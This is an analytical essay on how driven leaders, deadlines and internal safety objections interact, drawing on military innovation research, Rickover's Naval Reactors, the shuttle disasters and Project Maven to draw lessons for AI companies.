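# Driven leaders, speed and safety dissent inside AI organizations

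## Champions, sponsors and opponents: what military innovation research says

Military innovation research is a branch of political science and history that studies how armed forces come to adopt new weapons, organizations and ways of fighting. Much of it concerns champions, people who push an innovation through an organization with unusual persistence, often to their own detriment. The military literature also calls them advocates, zealots and mavericks. Champions rarely succeed without a sponsor, someone with more formal power who protects them and supplies money, authority or access.

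Both figures now appear in organizations that build or buy artificial intelligence. A driven leader may want a system in use within weeks, while an engineer or researcher further down thinks it is not safe enough to proceed as planned. Safety dissent is an objection of this kind from someone inside the organization. What happens to it when the leader is determined and the date is close, and which structures keep the objection under consideration long enough for somebody to act on it?

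Military cases are a reasonable place to start because military historians have written extensively about resistance to innovations, their failure and abandonment, and the conflict and power involved. Stott, Pendlebury and Tracey (2025) argue in *Organising Military Innovation* that organizational research has largely neglected these subjects.

### How an advocate wins

Vincent Davis, a political scientist who spent nearly a decade among US naval officers, published an early and influential model of military innovation in *The Politics of Innovation* (1967). He studied the Navy's efforts to deliver nuclear weapons from carrier aircraft, build nuclear propulsion plants and put ballistic missiles to sea, plus several cases from before the Second World War. Sloan (1994) sets out the model's steps in *The Revolution in Military Affairs and the Politics of Innovation*.

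The process starts with a middle-ranking officer, a lieutenant commander, commander or captain, who is seldom the inventor. He has technical knowledge that few others in the Navy share, and he cannot bear to see a thing done worse than it could be. Davis called him a passionate zealot who pays almost no attention to what the crusade does to his own career. He first recruits friends and colleagues of his own rank. However well that goes, he then looks for supporters in positions of power above him, forming a "vertical alliance" that Davis found essential. The coalition prefers to settle the matter inside the Navy, and it presents the change as a better way to do something the Navy already does rather than as a revolution. Davis suggested that advocates may have lacked the training to think through the strategic consequences, or may have sensed that an innovation is easier to sell while its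 consequences look small.

Opponents form a "counter-alliance" that usually starts among senior officers and recruits downward. Because nobody wants to look like an enemy of progress, its members typically argue that the innovation will cost too much. Sloan adds that later opponents made the same argument against even exploring an idea, as with President Reagan's missile defense program.

Davis observed that neither coalition based its case on the innovation's long-range consequences for international politics or military strategy. They argued over cost and over better ways of doing established jobs. This bears directly on safety, because it left no natural place in the argument for an officer who worried about what the innovation would do once it worked.

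*The Politics of Naval Innovation* (Hayes and Smith, 1994) tested Davis's model on two later programs, the Tomahawk cruise missile and the Aegis combat system, which defends ships against air attack. The officers who ran them, Walter Locke and Wayne Meyer, closely matched Davis's portrait. Neither had invented the system he promoted, and Meyer in particular had the technical depth and zeal Davis described. But both found allies outside the Navy, Locke in the office of the Secretary of Defense and Meyer wherever he could, including in Congress. That support was essential to the programs, and it almost guaranteed that neither man would rise far. Part of the reason was that the Navy's leaders did not want more officers like Hyman Rickover, the admiral in charge of nuclear propulsion, whose backing in Congress had put him more or less beyond the Navy's control.

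### Small improvements and radical departures

Ronald Kurth, a naval officer who later became a rear admiral, thought the literature lumped together very different kinds of innovation. In his 1970 Harvard dissertation, he separated incremental innovations from what he called innovative departures. An incremental innovation makes a weapon more useful when the service already has it. His examples from aircraft carriers were the angled deck, the steam catapult, which replaced the hydraulic one, and the mirror landing system, which replaced the officer who signalled pilots in. The Navy often made such changes and rewarded the people behind them.

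An innovative departure breaks with the technology behind existing weapons, so it threatens everyone who has built a career and loyalties around them. The nuclear submarine made conventional submarines obsolete, and Rickover mostly refused to let leaders of the conventional force move to the nuclear one. Kurth concluded that the Navy could not settle a conflict of that size internally. Davis saw advocates keeping the dispute inside the service, but Kurth held that a departure succeeds only with political help from outside.

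Kurth also described four ways people become zealots. Some are stuck at a low rank and find escape and adventure in innovation. William Sims, for example, was still a lieutenant at 43 when he took up the cause of better naval gunnery in 1901. Others rise quietly and reveal their plans once they have the rank to pursue them. A third group comes to see a conflict between what the country needs and what the service expects. Kurth put Billy Mitchell, the American campaigner for air power, in this group. Still others are assigned the work. Rickover and William Raborn, who ran the Polaris missile program, were unenthusiastic at first but became passionate in the job.

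The last route matters for any organization that makes one person responsible for delivering a product by a set date. If the job itself can make a person zealous, replacing an abrasive individual may not reduce the pressure.

Kurth, who sympathized with such people, advised giving the zealot funds, power and a team of his own choosing. He added, "Free him insofar as possible of bureaucratic layers of oversight authority." Hayes and Smith quote the passage in support of one of their own conclusions. The advice makes sense as a remedy for inertia, but the layers of oversight are also where people would normally take a safety objection.

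### Where the push comes from

Davis and Kurth studied the champion closely. Barry Posen and Stephen Rosen disagreed about who gets a reluctant military service to start changing.

Posen's *The Sources of Military Doctrine* (1984) compared Britain, France and Germany between the world wars. He argued that large organizations dislike uncertainty, so a military left to itself seldom changes its doctrine, meaning its settled ideas about how to fight. Change comes after a defeat, or when civilians with authority step in. Civilians rarely know enough to rewrite doctrine themselves, so they depend on mavericks inside the services for the details.

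In *Winning the Next War* (1991), Rosen examined 21 innovations and traced peacetime change to respected senior officers within the military. These officers form a new "theory of victory", an account of what the next war will look like and how to win it, and turn it into new tasks that people perform every day. They then create a promotion path so that young officers who practice the new specialty can become admirals and generals. Without that path, ambitious officers avoid the field and only the slow and the uninformed enter it. Rosen gave mavericks little credit because they lack the power to protect a junior officer's career. In his reading, Mitchell stiffened resistance to air power. Rickover himself created the myth that he fought the Navy over nuclear propulsion, which senior officers had backed before he became its most visible advocate.

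Each account is weak on cases that fit the other. Posen's civilians often know they are dissatisfied but not what they want. Rosen's example was Lyndon Johnson, who in 1967 asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff for imaginative ideas to end the war in Vietnam but could not give an order definite enough for anyone to obey. Imposed change also does not always last. In *Deviance and Innovation*, Drake and McClain (2024) cite the mine-resistant vehicles that Defense Secretary Robert Gates forced on the services during the Iraq and Afghanistan wars. The services later returned to their earlier purchasing priorities.

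Rosen's account is weakest on mavericks. Sloan suspects that he avoided the problem by choosing a definition that left out the famous ones. Hayes and Smith say he was wrong to discount mavericks and outside influence, because the Tomahawk program would never have begun without senior civilians in the Pentagon. The Tomahawk also looks like a counterexample to Sloan's claim, made the same year, that no major innovation in the US Navy supported Posen's thesis. Drake and McClain doubt that even powerful leaders can change a service as deeply as Rosen supposed. They think that more than thirty years after the Marine Corps published a new doctrine in 1989, Marines use its language but don't practice it much.

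Hayes and Smith concluded that no single theory dominated and that a mixture of theories came closer to reality. The debate continues in *The Innovation Imperative* (Small Wars Journal, 2025), where Matthew Revels and Eric Uribe defend top-down change against the US Army's current preference for bottom-up experiments.

The promotion path may be the mechanism in either book that matters most to a person with a safety objection. It gives a generation of ambitious people a stake in the innovation, and they can see without being told how doubting it would hurt their careers.

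### When the innovation does harm

Nearly all of this research studies innovations that succeeded. Davis acknowledged this limitation in his own work. He had trouble finding advocates who had lost, because even their opponents in the Navy helped shield them from scrutiny, and those he found told him little. He therefore could not compare winning strategies with losing ones, or say how much career risk an advocate runs. Rosen looked for failed American innovations and mostly found failures to innovate. Drake and McClain observe that nearly every study in the field assumes innovation is good in itself.

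In *Dangerous Changes* (2022), the political scientist Kendrick Kuo argues that innovation is most likely to weaken an armed force when its commitments exceed its resources. An overstretched service is drawn to a new capability that promises to do everything with less. Proposals become more radical, officers interpret weak evidence favorably, and vetting speeds up. Meanwhile, the service cuts older capabilities to pay for the new one before anyone knows whether it works.

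Kuo's main case is the British army, and his account contradicts the popular story that it failed in the desert because hidebound generals had ignored advocates of the tank. According to a summary in War Room (2026), the online journal of the US Army War College, the interwar army was radical. It created an experimental mechanized force, ran inventive exercises and wrote forward-looking doctrine. That doctrine proved largely unsuited to the fighting in North Africa in 1941 and 1942 because it put too much weight on tanks and too little on getting tanks, infantry and artillery to work together. Kuo's dissertation, *Military Magic*, adds comparisons with German armor, with American strategic air forces before the Korean War and with the "pentomic" divisions into which the US Army reorganized itself in the 1950s. A handful of historical cases cannot show how common such failures are, but they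 do show that the people pushing for change are not always the more competent side.

Kuo calls the opponents maintainers. He argues that their long quarrel with the innovators is useful because it separates good ideas from merely new ones. In desperate circumstances, the quarrel no longer filters ideas this way. Innovators can explain away almost any bad trial because their explanations can be true: the test was artificial, the prototype is unfinished, or somebody will solve the remaining problems later.

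Champions also have everyday reasons to oversell. *On Optimism About New Military Technologies*, an article in the Texas National Security Review, attributes inflated forecasts partly to program managers who misrepresent their programs to get money. Officials and contractors called the Navy's electromagnetic rail gun revolutionary. The Navy spent about $500 million on it over fifteen years and cancelled it in 2021. Its barrels wore out quickly, and ships could not supply enough power. The article finds similar optimism among entrepreneurs who sell AI to the military, and recommends independent reviews and phased investment.

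### Telling an objector from an obstructor

Most of this literature treats opponents as obstacles to the champion. Davis says they cite cost because they dare not cite tradition. Kurth describes them as defending a way of life, and Posen describes them as avoiding uncertainty. Drake and McClain compare the military reaction to change with the body's reaction to an infection. These descriptions are often accurate, but none of them would help an admiral or a chief executive decide whether an engineer who objects is protecting a budget or has found a fault in the reactor.

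Davis remarked in a footnote that, unless all proposals are equally sound, opponents are valuable because they filter out the bad ones, but he did not build this into his model. Kuo goes much further by identifying conditions in which to distrust a champion's claims, though his theory does not show which objection to believe.

The case for a bias toward helping champions weakens as the possible harm from a mistake grows and spreads to people who never agreed to the risk. A defender of the older theories could justify that bias by arguing that large organizations suffer far more from inertia than from haste, and for the Navy of the 1950s that may be so.

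An objector's motive is a poor guide to whether the objection is sound. An officer who fears for his career in conventional submarines may be right about a weak weld even when an engineer with nothing to gain is wrong about it. It is more useful to ask whether the objection names a way the system could fail, and whether the objector can say in advance what result would settle the matter. Someone who answers every passed test with a demand for another is probably obstructing. But a new kind of system can be dangerous in ways nobody can yet specify, so an honest objector may have only a vague unease and a record of being right.

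Because no outsider can reliably sort the cases when the decision is made, stop authority matters a great deal. This is the recognized power to halt a test, a training run or a release without the champion's consent. It lets an objector pause the work while the argument continues, instead of first having to persuade the leader whose plans the objection upsets.

### Voice, exit, silence and charisma

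An insider who disagrees with the work but cannot stop it can object, leave or say nothing. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman studied how people respond when a firm or other organization gets worse. He called leaving "exit" and trying to change the organization from within "voice". Loyalty holds people back from leaving. A loyal member may fight harder for change or wait in silence for things to improve.

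Hirschman argued that the threat to leave gives voice some of its force, because managers listen to people they could lose. But he also argued that the members who care most about quality are often the first to leave, and the organization then loses the voices it most needs. Naval officers, whose governing value Kurth took to be loyalty, could not move to a competing navy, but an AI researcher can change employers in a week, so losing these members is an acute problem for AI organizations.

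Silence is harder to observe, and it depends a good deal on the kind of authority the leader has. The German sociologist Max Weber distinguished authority based on law and office, authority based on tradition, and charismatic authority, which rests on followers' belief in a leader's exceptional personal qualities. Charismatic authority is unstable, in Weber's account, because the leader has to keep proving those qualities through success. Doubts about the schedule can then sound like a loss of faith in the leader, and a delay can look like the failure that ends other people's faith, so people may keep quiet without being told to. A program manager with a budget and a deadline can also create plenty of pressure through the authority of the position, without any charisma.

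### Where AI companies differ

The naval model fits some AI cases with little change. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who drove the Pentagon's Project Maven, held about the rank Davis would have predicted. The model fits much less well at frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models.

In AI organizations, the champion is often the chief executive. Davis's commander had to persuade his peers and then admirals, any of whom could refuse him, whereas a chief executive already controls hiring, promotion and schedules. The sponsors are investors, who supply capital and expect a return on it. The opponents are researchers and safety staff, who have less power than the person they oppose. The only obvious counterpart to the counter-alliance of senior officers is a board of directors, if it is willing and able to act. Posen's intervening civilians would be regulators,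 who may know even less about the technology than a president knew about tactics.

AI labs also differ from militaries in how much their rivals affect them. Davis found that arguments over naval innovations seldom depended on what an enemy could do, unless the innovation answered a specific threat, and Rosen judged American military research largely unaffected by the activities of potential enemies. Rival AI labs launch products publicly and often, and each launch can create a deadline overnight, even though its date is no evidence of whether a lab's own system is safe.

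Kuo's theory needs adjusting before it applies to AI labs. A lab whose funding grows every year does not face shrinking resources in his sense, but it is short of time. A company can promise more than it can test before the promised date, and it then sacrifices evaluation, whereas the British army sacrificed its older skills. This extends Kuo's argument, and only the record of particular companies can confirm it.

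Software also makes it harder to identify when a decision is made. Internal deployment is the use of a model by the company's own staff or systems before or without public release, so a model may be doing consequential work well before any launch that outsiders could question. Labs have tried to write rules for such decisions. A safety framework is a company's published policy on which model capabilities trigger which tests, safeguards or pauses. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It is meant to make the champion show that the system is safe, instead of making the objector show that it is dangerous. Much depends on who judges the case and whether the champion can rewrite the framework when it becomes inconvenient.

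### Six questions for each case

A reactor program and a chatbot launch have little in common on the surface. Six questions make them comparable.

1. Who was the champion, and who could remove them? A colonel has a chain of command above him. A founder who controls the votes may have nobody.
2. What set the deadline? It may have been a war, a budget cycle, a promise to investors or a competitor's announcement, and some deadlines move more easily than others.
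3. Who objected, and how? The answer should cover those who left and, as far as anyone can establish it, those who kept quiet.
4. Who could stop the work? Power that exists in a document counts for less than power that somebody has used.
5. What happened?
6. Did the objection prove right?

The last question is the hardest to answer fairly. A launch that harms nobody does not show that the objector was wrong, since a one-in-ten risk causes no harm nine times out of ten. An accident shows that the objector was right only if it happened in roughly the way the objector feared.

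## Rickover and Naval Reactors: a domineering leader who required objections

Hyman Rickover ran the US Navy's nuclear propulsion program from 1948 to 1982, and he put the first nuclear submarine to sea less than three years after workers laid its keel. He bullied contractors, subordinates and, when he could, the Navy. Yet engineers at Naval Reactors, the organization he built, put their technical disagreements in writing and sent the ones they could not settle to the top. NASA, which had no leader like him, lost two space shuttles after its managers failed to act on engineers' warnings.

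### A submarine on a fixed date

In 1946 the Navy sent Rickover, then a captain, and a few other officers to Oak Ridge, Tennessee, to learn about nuclear energy. The Navy's leaders mostly wanted nuclear weapons for their aircraft carriers and cared much less about a nuclear engine. In the foreword to Duncan's *Rickover and the Nuclear Navy* (1990), a submariner who later served on the nuclear-powered *Triton* recalls his superiors warning him that too much interest in Rickover would hurt his career. Rickover went over the heads of some of his superiors and won a supporting directive from Chester Nimitz, the Chief of Naval Operations.

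Nimitz was an early sponsor. Rickover also held two posts at once, one in the Navy and one at the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency then in charge of nuclear research. If officials in one refused him, he could try the other.

President Truman authorized the submarine *Nautilus* in August 1950. Accounts differ on who set the schedule. According to a timeline by the Naval Reactors Historical Association (NR-HA), Truman dictated the January 1955 date for sea trials when he authorized the ship. According to a 1975 book review in the Dartmouth Alumni Magazine, Rickover set the schedule. The Navy met the date. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, work on the keel began on June 14, 1952, and the submarine got under way on nuclear power on January 17, 1955.

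Rickover's group supervised the construction of the ship and of a prototype reactor plant in the Idaho desert at nearly the same time, so it had little chance to apply lessons from one to the other. In one test, the prototype ran for 96 hours to simulate an Atlantic crossing. A steam generator developed small leaks, and staff from Westinghouse, the reactor contractor, argued among themselves about shutting down, but the run continued. In its history of the episode, Idaho National Laboratory judges that the leaks endangered nobody because of where they were, but adds that an accident might have made a nuclear navy politically impossible.

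Rickover's fellow engineering officers tried to end his career. Selection boards passed him over for rear admiral twice, which normally forces a captain to retire. According to TIME's *The Man in Tempo 3*, they refused him the second time a day after the Secretary of the Navy had decorated him, despite pleas from the Secretary and the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission. In 1953 a Senate committee held up the promotions of 39 other captains until the Navy explained itself. TIME reported that the new Secretary then ordered a special board to choose one rear admiral qualified in atomic propulsion for ships, and everyone knew he meant Rickover.

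From then on, the Navy's ordinary way of removing an officer did not work on Rickover, but an accident could still force him out. The *Triton* officer writes that Rickover knew his enemies would use even a small accident to get rid of him, and that a serious one would set the program back. He made crews tear out finished installations on the mere suspicion of a fault. He had at least as much to fear from a hidden flaw as from a delay, which helps explain why such an impatient man wanted bad news early.

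### How a disagreement reached the admiral

In 2003 the board investigating the loss of the shuttle *Columbia* and a joint NASA and Navy team each examined Naval Reactors as a possible model for NASA. The joint team's findings appear in a progress report by NASA (2003). Both studies came two decades after Rickover had left, and a Naval Reactors official helped verify the joint team's account, so they describe the mature system, largely as its own managers understood it.

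A technical decision often began at one of two contractor-run laboratories. Engineers there had to write their recommendation without first asking headquarters to agree to it. If colleagues disagreed, the recommendation had to include their opinions and explain why the author had not followed them. An engineer at headquarters then wrote a reply and circulated it to the specialists whose work it affected. Each specialist had to be satisfied with both the part in his or her own field and the action as a whole. The director received a pink copy of the reply when it was first written and could put the reply on hold.

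When two engineers could not agree, their section heads might step in. If that failed, whoever still disagreed wrote a dissent. The director then discussed the dissent and the proposed action, and either decided or asked for more analysis. Headquarters also expected contractors to object to any ruling they thought was technically wrong.

Other channels bypassed the managers. Field offices at the shipyards and laboratories belonged to headquarters, not to the organizations they monitored. The heads of these offices and of the main contractors wrote to the director every two weeks and spoke to him privately at least as often. Captains of nuclear ships wrote to him every quarter, and about forty people reported directly to him. A manager could therefore hide a problem only if many other people also kept quiet.

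The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) highlighted how Naval Reactors encouraged minority opinions and "bad news". The program's leaders continually reminded managers that they had to examine a decision critically themselves when nobody dissented. Admiral Frank Bowman, the director at the time, told NASA's team that he was uncomfortable if he heard no differing opinions before an important decision.

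None of this gave an engineer the authority to stop work. Even the reactor safety section had no veto. It had the same standing as the other sections, and safety disputes went up to the director like any other technical dispute. But an engineer could withhold agreement, which forced the director to decide personally, with the written objection in front of him.

The system also weakened some of the usual reasons for haste. The main contractors received a fixed fee on top of their costs, with no bonuses, so they earned nothing extra by finishing early. Staff routinely reported trivial failures. In 1991 congressional auditors reviewed more than 1,700 of about 12,000 event reports from the program's land-based reactors and found mostly insignificant events, such as blown fuses and loose wires.

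By 2003 Naval Reactors had accumulated more than 5,400 reactor-years of operation without a reactor accident. This record is strong evidence for the system as a whole but weaker evidence for the rules on dissent, because the program also had conservative designs and hand-picked staff, and nobody can separate the effects.

### *Thresher* and SUBSAFE

On April 10, 1963, the nuclear submarine *Thresher* sank during a deep test dive with 129 people aboard. The exact cause is unknown, but the *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan* (2003) gave Congress the Navy's best reconstruction. At least one brazed pipe joint probably failed and flooded the engine room. Salt water shorted electrical equipment, the reactor shut down and the submarine lost propulsion. Ice then blocked the air system that should have emptied the ballast tanks and brought the ship up.

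During *Thresher*'s last maintenance period, shipyard inspectors tried a new ultrasonic test on 145 of its roughly 3,000 brazed joints, on the understanding that the testing would not delay the vessel. They found that 14 percent of those were substandard. At that rate, the submarine had more than 400 substandard joints when it sailed.

Within two months the Navy created SUBSAFE, a program that certifies that a submarine can keep water out and recover if water gets in. Certification requires signed records of the materials, work and tests, and the Navy will not certify work without them, even if it was done well.

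Three independent offices at headquarters divide the responsibility. Program managers handle cost and schedule. A technical authority is in charge of the requirements and decides on exceptions, and a safety office audits compliance. Before sea trials, the official who certifies the ship must verify that everyone agrees and that any dissent has been discussed and resolved.

Between 1915 and 1963 the Navy lost sixteen submarines to causes other than combat, about one every three years. In the next forty years it lost one, the *Scorpion*, in 1968. *Scorpion* was not SUBSAFE certified, and Sullivan testified that the program would not have prevented its loss. Submarine design and training also changed over those decades, so SUBSAFE probably accounts for only part of the improvement.

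Discipline still slipped. Reviews in the mid-1980s found that past success had made people complacent and that they had begun to treat the standards as goals rather than requirements. The Navy set up the independent safety office in 1985, during those reviews.

The sinking of *Thresher* also shows a limit to the reactor record. It does not count as a reactor accident, but the loss of propulsion contributed to the crew's deaths. Engineers can debate their own part of a system thoroughly and still miss a danger in how it interacts with the other parts.

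### Two shuttles

On the evening of January 27, 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's solid rocket boosters, advised NASA by teleconference not to launch *Challenger* the next morning. They feared that cold weather would keep the rubber O-rings from sealing the booster joints. NASA managers challenged the advice. Thiokol's managers asked to confer privately, overrode their engineers and then recommended launch. A booster joint failed in roughly the way the engineers had feared, and *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds into its flight, killing all seven people aboard.

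The presidential commission on the Challenger accident, chaired by William Rogers, found that the officials who made the final launch decision did not know about the engineers' opposition. Naval Reactors' rules required recommendations to include any dissent, so a contractor's managers could overrule their engineers but could not properly present the result as unanimous.

The Rogers Commission told NASA to create a safety office with direct authority and independence from the programs it oversaw. NASA created the office within months. But the Columbia Accident Investigation Board later found that the office's head never received direct authority, and that safety staff still depended on the programs for money. A shuttle program could decide how much safety work to "buy". At the Johnson Space Center, one official held overlapping safety roles for the center, the program and headquarters, so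 he had to independently assess his own activities.

*Columbia* launched in January 2003. According to Space.com's *Columbia Report Faults NASA Culture, Government Oversight*, a chunk of foam broke away 81.7 seconds after liftoff and breached the left wing. Engineers assigned to assess the damage asked for images of the shuttle in orbit, but managers refused, so the engineers had to show that the shuttle was in danger without those images. The accident investigation board wrote that NASA had "inverted this burden of proof", because an organization running a dangerous operation should have to prove that the operation is safe.

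Their concern got less attention as it moved up the hierarchy. The team's briefing took forty minutes at one level and became a three-minute item at the next. Worried emails between engineers never reached the managers running the mission. The head of that management group admitted in an email that the rationale for flying after an earlier foam strike had been "lousy". Safety staff attended the meetings but were largely silent. *Columbia* broke up on re-entry on February 1, and another seven astronauts died.

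Schedule pressure contributed to both accidents, but nobody at NASA dominated the agency as Rickover had dominated Naval Reactors. Managers with only ordinary authority still kept the objections from affecting decisions.

### An authority outside the program

In 2002, a task force had suggested giving an independent safety office one of three "keys" to each launch. NASA and the main contractor would hold the other two, and any of the three could stop the launch. The board thought the idea imperfect but agreed that someone outside the program needed the power to halt a flight.

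Its own proposal went further. An independent technical engineering authority would own the shuttle's technical requirements, decide what counted as an anomaly and verify that each shuttle was ready to launch. Headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. Only the authority could grant waivers, which mattered because NASA had granted them for 3,233 of the 4,222 components it listed as able to destroy the shuttle and its crew if they failed. More than a third of those waivers had not been reviewed in ten years.

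The board drew on Naval Reactors, SUBSAFE and the Aerospace Corporation, a nonprofit that independently verifies Air Force launches. Air Force rockets checked this way failed 2.9 percent of the time, compared with 14.6 percent for commercial ones, although military and commercial launches differ in other ways. All three were known successes, and the board did not look for organizations that had an independent authority and failed anyway.

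Naval Reactors is also an odd precedent for separating safety from the program. The board said it kept technical authority apart from program management, but NASA's team found that it had total responsibility for both, and that it managed its own reactor programs so that budgets and schedules would not affect safety. Within the office, technical managers could withhold agreement from a program manager, but both answered to the same director. SUBSAFE is much closer to what the board recommended, and closer to the kind of office some people now propose for AI companies.

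NASA first responded by planning a new engineering and safety center at its Langley site. But at a House hearing in October 2003, the committee chairman said the agency's early ideas for reorganizing fell "significantly short of the mark", according to SpaceRef's *Space Station Incident Highlights Need For NASA Reorganization*. NASA gave its chief engineer independent technical authority before shuttle flights resumed in 2005. It later divided the role among engineering, safety and medical authorities, many of them based at its field centers.

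### Dissent about Rickover

The *Triton* officer admired Rickover but compared him to a tyrant. Rickover interviewed every officer who wanted nuclear training, and the interviews were notorious for invective and seldom covered nuclear engineering. Contractors had to be servile to keep his business. He claimed to enjoy professional argument, but "there was only one ultimate authority", and people who were slow to recognize this tended to lose their jobs. He removed potential successors as soon as he identified them. Naval critics also accused him of suppressing rival submarine designs, including a late-1960s concept called CONFORM, in favor of the faster boat that became the Los Angeles class.

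Outsiders kept Rickover in his job for decades. He was due to retire in 1964, but one President after another granted his appeals for two-year extensions, according to TIME's 1986 obituary, *Hyman George Rickover*. He left at 82, against his will. In 1985 the Secretary of the Navy censured him for accepting $68,703 in gifts from General Dynamics, which built many of his submarines.

On the whole, Rickover's system protected dissent about reactors but not dissent about Rickover. An objection to a valve or a procedure had a form, a set of reviewers and a person obliged to rule on it. Objections to his judgment, his choice of designs or his refusal to leave went to Rickover himself, or to a Congress that usually took his side.

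The two kinds of objection overlap, because whether an 81-year-old director should still make every final decision is also a question about reactor safety. The *Triton* officer says that Rickover did not take his own declining abilities into account. Written dissents could do little about that problem because Rickover read them himself.

Fear could also have suppressed purely technical objections. Rickover treated defects as grounds for dismissal, which gave people a reason to hide them. He had inspectors X-ray pipes, and his representatives in shipyards and factories sent him weekly reports that nobody else saw, so he did not have to rely on people to come forward. People in the yards called the representatives "Rickover's spies". The field office letters that impressed NASA's visitors in 2003 closely resemble those reports, so the same channel seems to have served both safety and personal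 control. The absence of reactor accidents suggests that enough bad news got through, but it doesn't show how many objections people kept to themselves.

### The 1982 order

Rickover retired on January 31, 1982, and President Reagan signed Executive Order 12344 the next day. Bowman explained in *2003 Bowman Testimony House Committee on Science* that the order was meant to preserve the authority and responsibilities Rickover had established. The director must hold decision-making posts in both the Navy and the Department of Energy, which inherited the Atomic Energy Commission's part of the program. The director must also have a technical background in naval nuclear propulsion, and the President must approve the appointment (Reagan Library, 1982). A naval officer in the post is nominated for full admiral. The term is eight years, and the two departments' secretaries can shorten or extend it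 only if they agree.

The order gave the office the rank and job security that Rickover had obtained through personal politics. His successors could expect four stars with the job, without needing senators to rescue their promotions as he had. Instead of relying on repeated extensions, they could plan for eight years, long enough to see the results of their own shortcuts. Neither department could dismiss a director on its own. The fixed term also set an expected departure date for each director, which Rickover never accepted for himself.

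These provisions protect a director equally well whether that person welcomes objections or punishes them. The practices that helped dissenters, such as written dissents and direct letters to the director, depended on internal procedures and training. From 1996 to 2003, Naval Reactors taught more than 5,000 of its people about the *Challenger* decision. Senior NASA managers sat in on the 143rd session in May 2003, three months after the loss of *Columbia*.

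Some of Rickover's approach was hard to write down. In *Nuclear Navy*, Hewlett and Duncan (1974) looked for a "magic formula" that others could copy, and noted that Rickover and his staff had been unable to define it. Still, the 2003 descriptions suggest that the habit of inviting technical objections outlasted him by at least twenty years.

The legal protection has lasted longer. A later President could have revoked the executive order with a signature, but Congress prevented this by writing the order's terms into statute, and it re-enacted them in December 2025. Under the U.S. Code's *Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program* (2025), they remain in force "until changed by law", so neither the director nor the secretaries above the director can rewrite them when a deadline is close.

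## Project Maven: a Marine colonel brings AI into the Pentagon

Project Maven is a US military program that began in 2017 by using AI to pick out objects in drone video. It grew into a targeting platform that every branch of the armed forces now uses. Drew Cukor, a Marine intelligence officer, ran it from the start until late 2021. Unlike Rickover, who built his own organization, Cukor worked inside an enormous existing department. He felt that its bureaucracy repeatedly let down the troops it sent to fight.

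Most of the inside story comes from Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who spoke with Cukor every Friday for a year and published *Project Maven* in 2026. The program's budget is classified, and reporters have failed for years to get its records through freedom of information requests. Kraus (2026), in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, praises the book's neutrality but says some sources may have given Manson a curated picture, which few outsiders can check.

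### From a useless server to an approved program

A few months after the September 11 attacks, Cukor took a computer server into Kandahar, Afghanistan. It filled a seat on the helicopter. He kept the names of al-Qaeda targets in Excel tables and drew the links between them in PowerPoint. Fighting had blown in the windows of the room where he worked, and the server was most useful as a heater, Manson recalled in Hendrix's interview *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (2026).

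Ten years later Cukor helped bring software from Palantir, a data analysis company, to US forces in Afghanistan. It had 250 users within eight weeks. Once the software combined their records, the users could see that US forces had raided one location at least 20 times.

Cukor later moved to the Pentagon, where he proposed using computer vision, software that identifies objects in images, on drone footage. Robert Work, the deputy secretary of defense, liked the idea and asked for a demonstration. A colleague of Cukor's went to San Francisco and paid a startup $120,000 to train a model on unclassified video. The model put a white dot on the screen whenever a particular object appeared. The demonstration was crude, but it impressed Work, who formally approved Project Maven in April 2017. He wanted AI in the field by the end of the year.

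Cukor mostly fits Davis's model of the middle-ranking advocate. He had technical knowledge that few officers shared, he had not invented the technology, and he found a sponsor far above him in Work. Work supported the effort because he feared that China and Russia together could outmatch the United States in people and industry, and he saw autonomous systems as a way to stay ahead. Jack Shanahan, an Air Force general, became Maven's director and public face, while Cukor, as its chief, drove the daily work.

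Cukor (2026), in *I helped build the Pentagon’s AI transformation*, credits senior leaders who fought for Maven "personally and bureaucratically". Shanahan's next job, leading the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, gives some idea of what such a fight involves. He asked a House subcommittee for funding that left room to experiment, but the members wanted a line-by-line account. He told Steckler (2026), in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, that he left feeling as if he had been "punched in the face for 30 minutes".

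Maven's backers also presented it much as Davis's officers had presented their innovations, as a better way to do an existing job. They said publicly that it would help analysts who could not keep up with the video. But Manson, in *Inside the rise of Project Maven and AI warfare*, reports that Cukor and his backers meant from the start to use AI to target people and objects. At the time, people speaking for the program said it had nothing to do with targeting, so anyone who objected to AI targeting was objecting to something the Pentagon denied doing.

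### Somalia and the first deadline

The team met Work's deadline by sending algorithms to Somalia. The armed services were resisting, and someone on the team knew a commander there. Manson told Hendrix that a failure in Somalia would also have upset fewer people. This was a sensible way to protect the program, but it did not protect Somalis from mistaken detections.

The special operators who received the software found it useless and disconnected it. It assessed each frame of video separately, so its markings flickered, and it flagged far too many things. Maven then sent somebody who understood drone video to work alongside the analysts and persuade them to try again. Together they adjusted details such as whether to mark an object with a box or with a solid blob, which might hide a weapon on someone's shoulder. During a live raid, an algorithm spotted a person hiding in bushes whom the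 human screeners had missed. Even so, more than half of Maven's detections were wrong, according to Kraus.

An error rate that high does not by itself prove that the team fielded the software recklessly. Finding one hidden gunman may justify several false alarms if analysts only use detections to decide where to look, but the same rate is intolerable if somebody fires on a detection without checking it. The operators in Somalia could also unplug the system without asking Cukor, which gave them a rough form of stop authority.

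Cukor argued that the military could improve AI, and learn to trust it, only by using it in real wars before it was ready. The experience in Somalia partly supports him, because the adjustments came from working with real users. But a trial on recorded video would probably have exposed the flickering without a live operation.

Maven reached more than 60 sites in 2018. Cukor then commissioned a digital map that would combine many kinds of intelligence, and Palantir's version became the Maven Smart System. Its largest early test came after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, when US forces used it to help the Ukrainians find targets.

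Maven worked badly at first. Engineers had trained its vision models on data from the Middle East, and they struggled to recognize tanks in snow. The display lagged by as much as eight seconds because data was crossing the Atlantic up to four times, Manson told the radio program Fresh Air (2026). Contractors retrained the models overnight, and by May the Army's 18th Airborne Corps was frequently passing "points of interest" to Ukraine. The Americans chose that phrase to avoid appearing to fight Russia directly. They passed 70 points on some days and 267 on the record day.

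Maven then spread through the US military, and in 2025 NATO acquired a version of the Smart System. It still had critics among its users, including a senior commander who gave it a C-plus in 2023.
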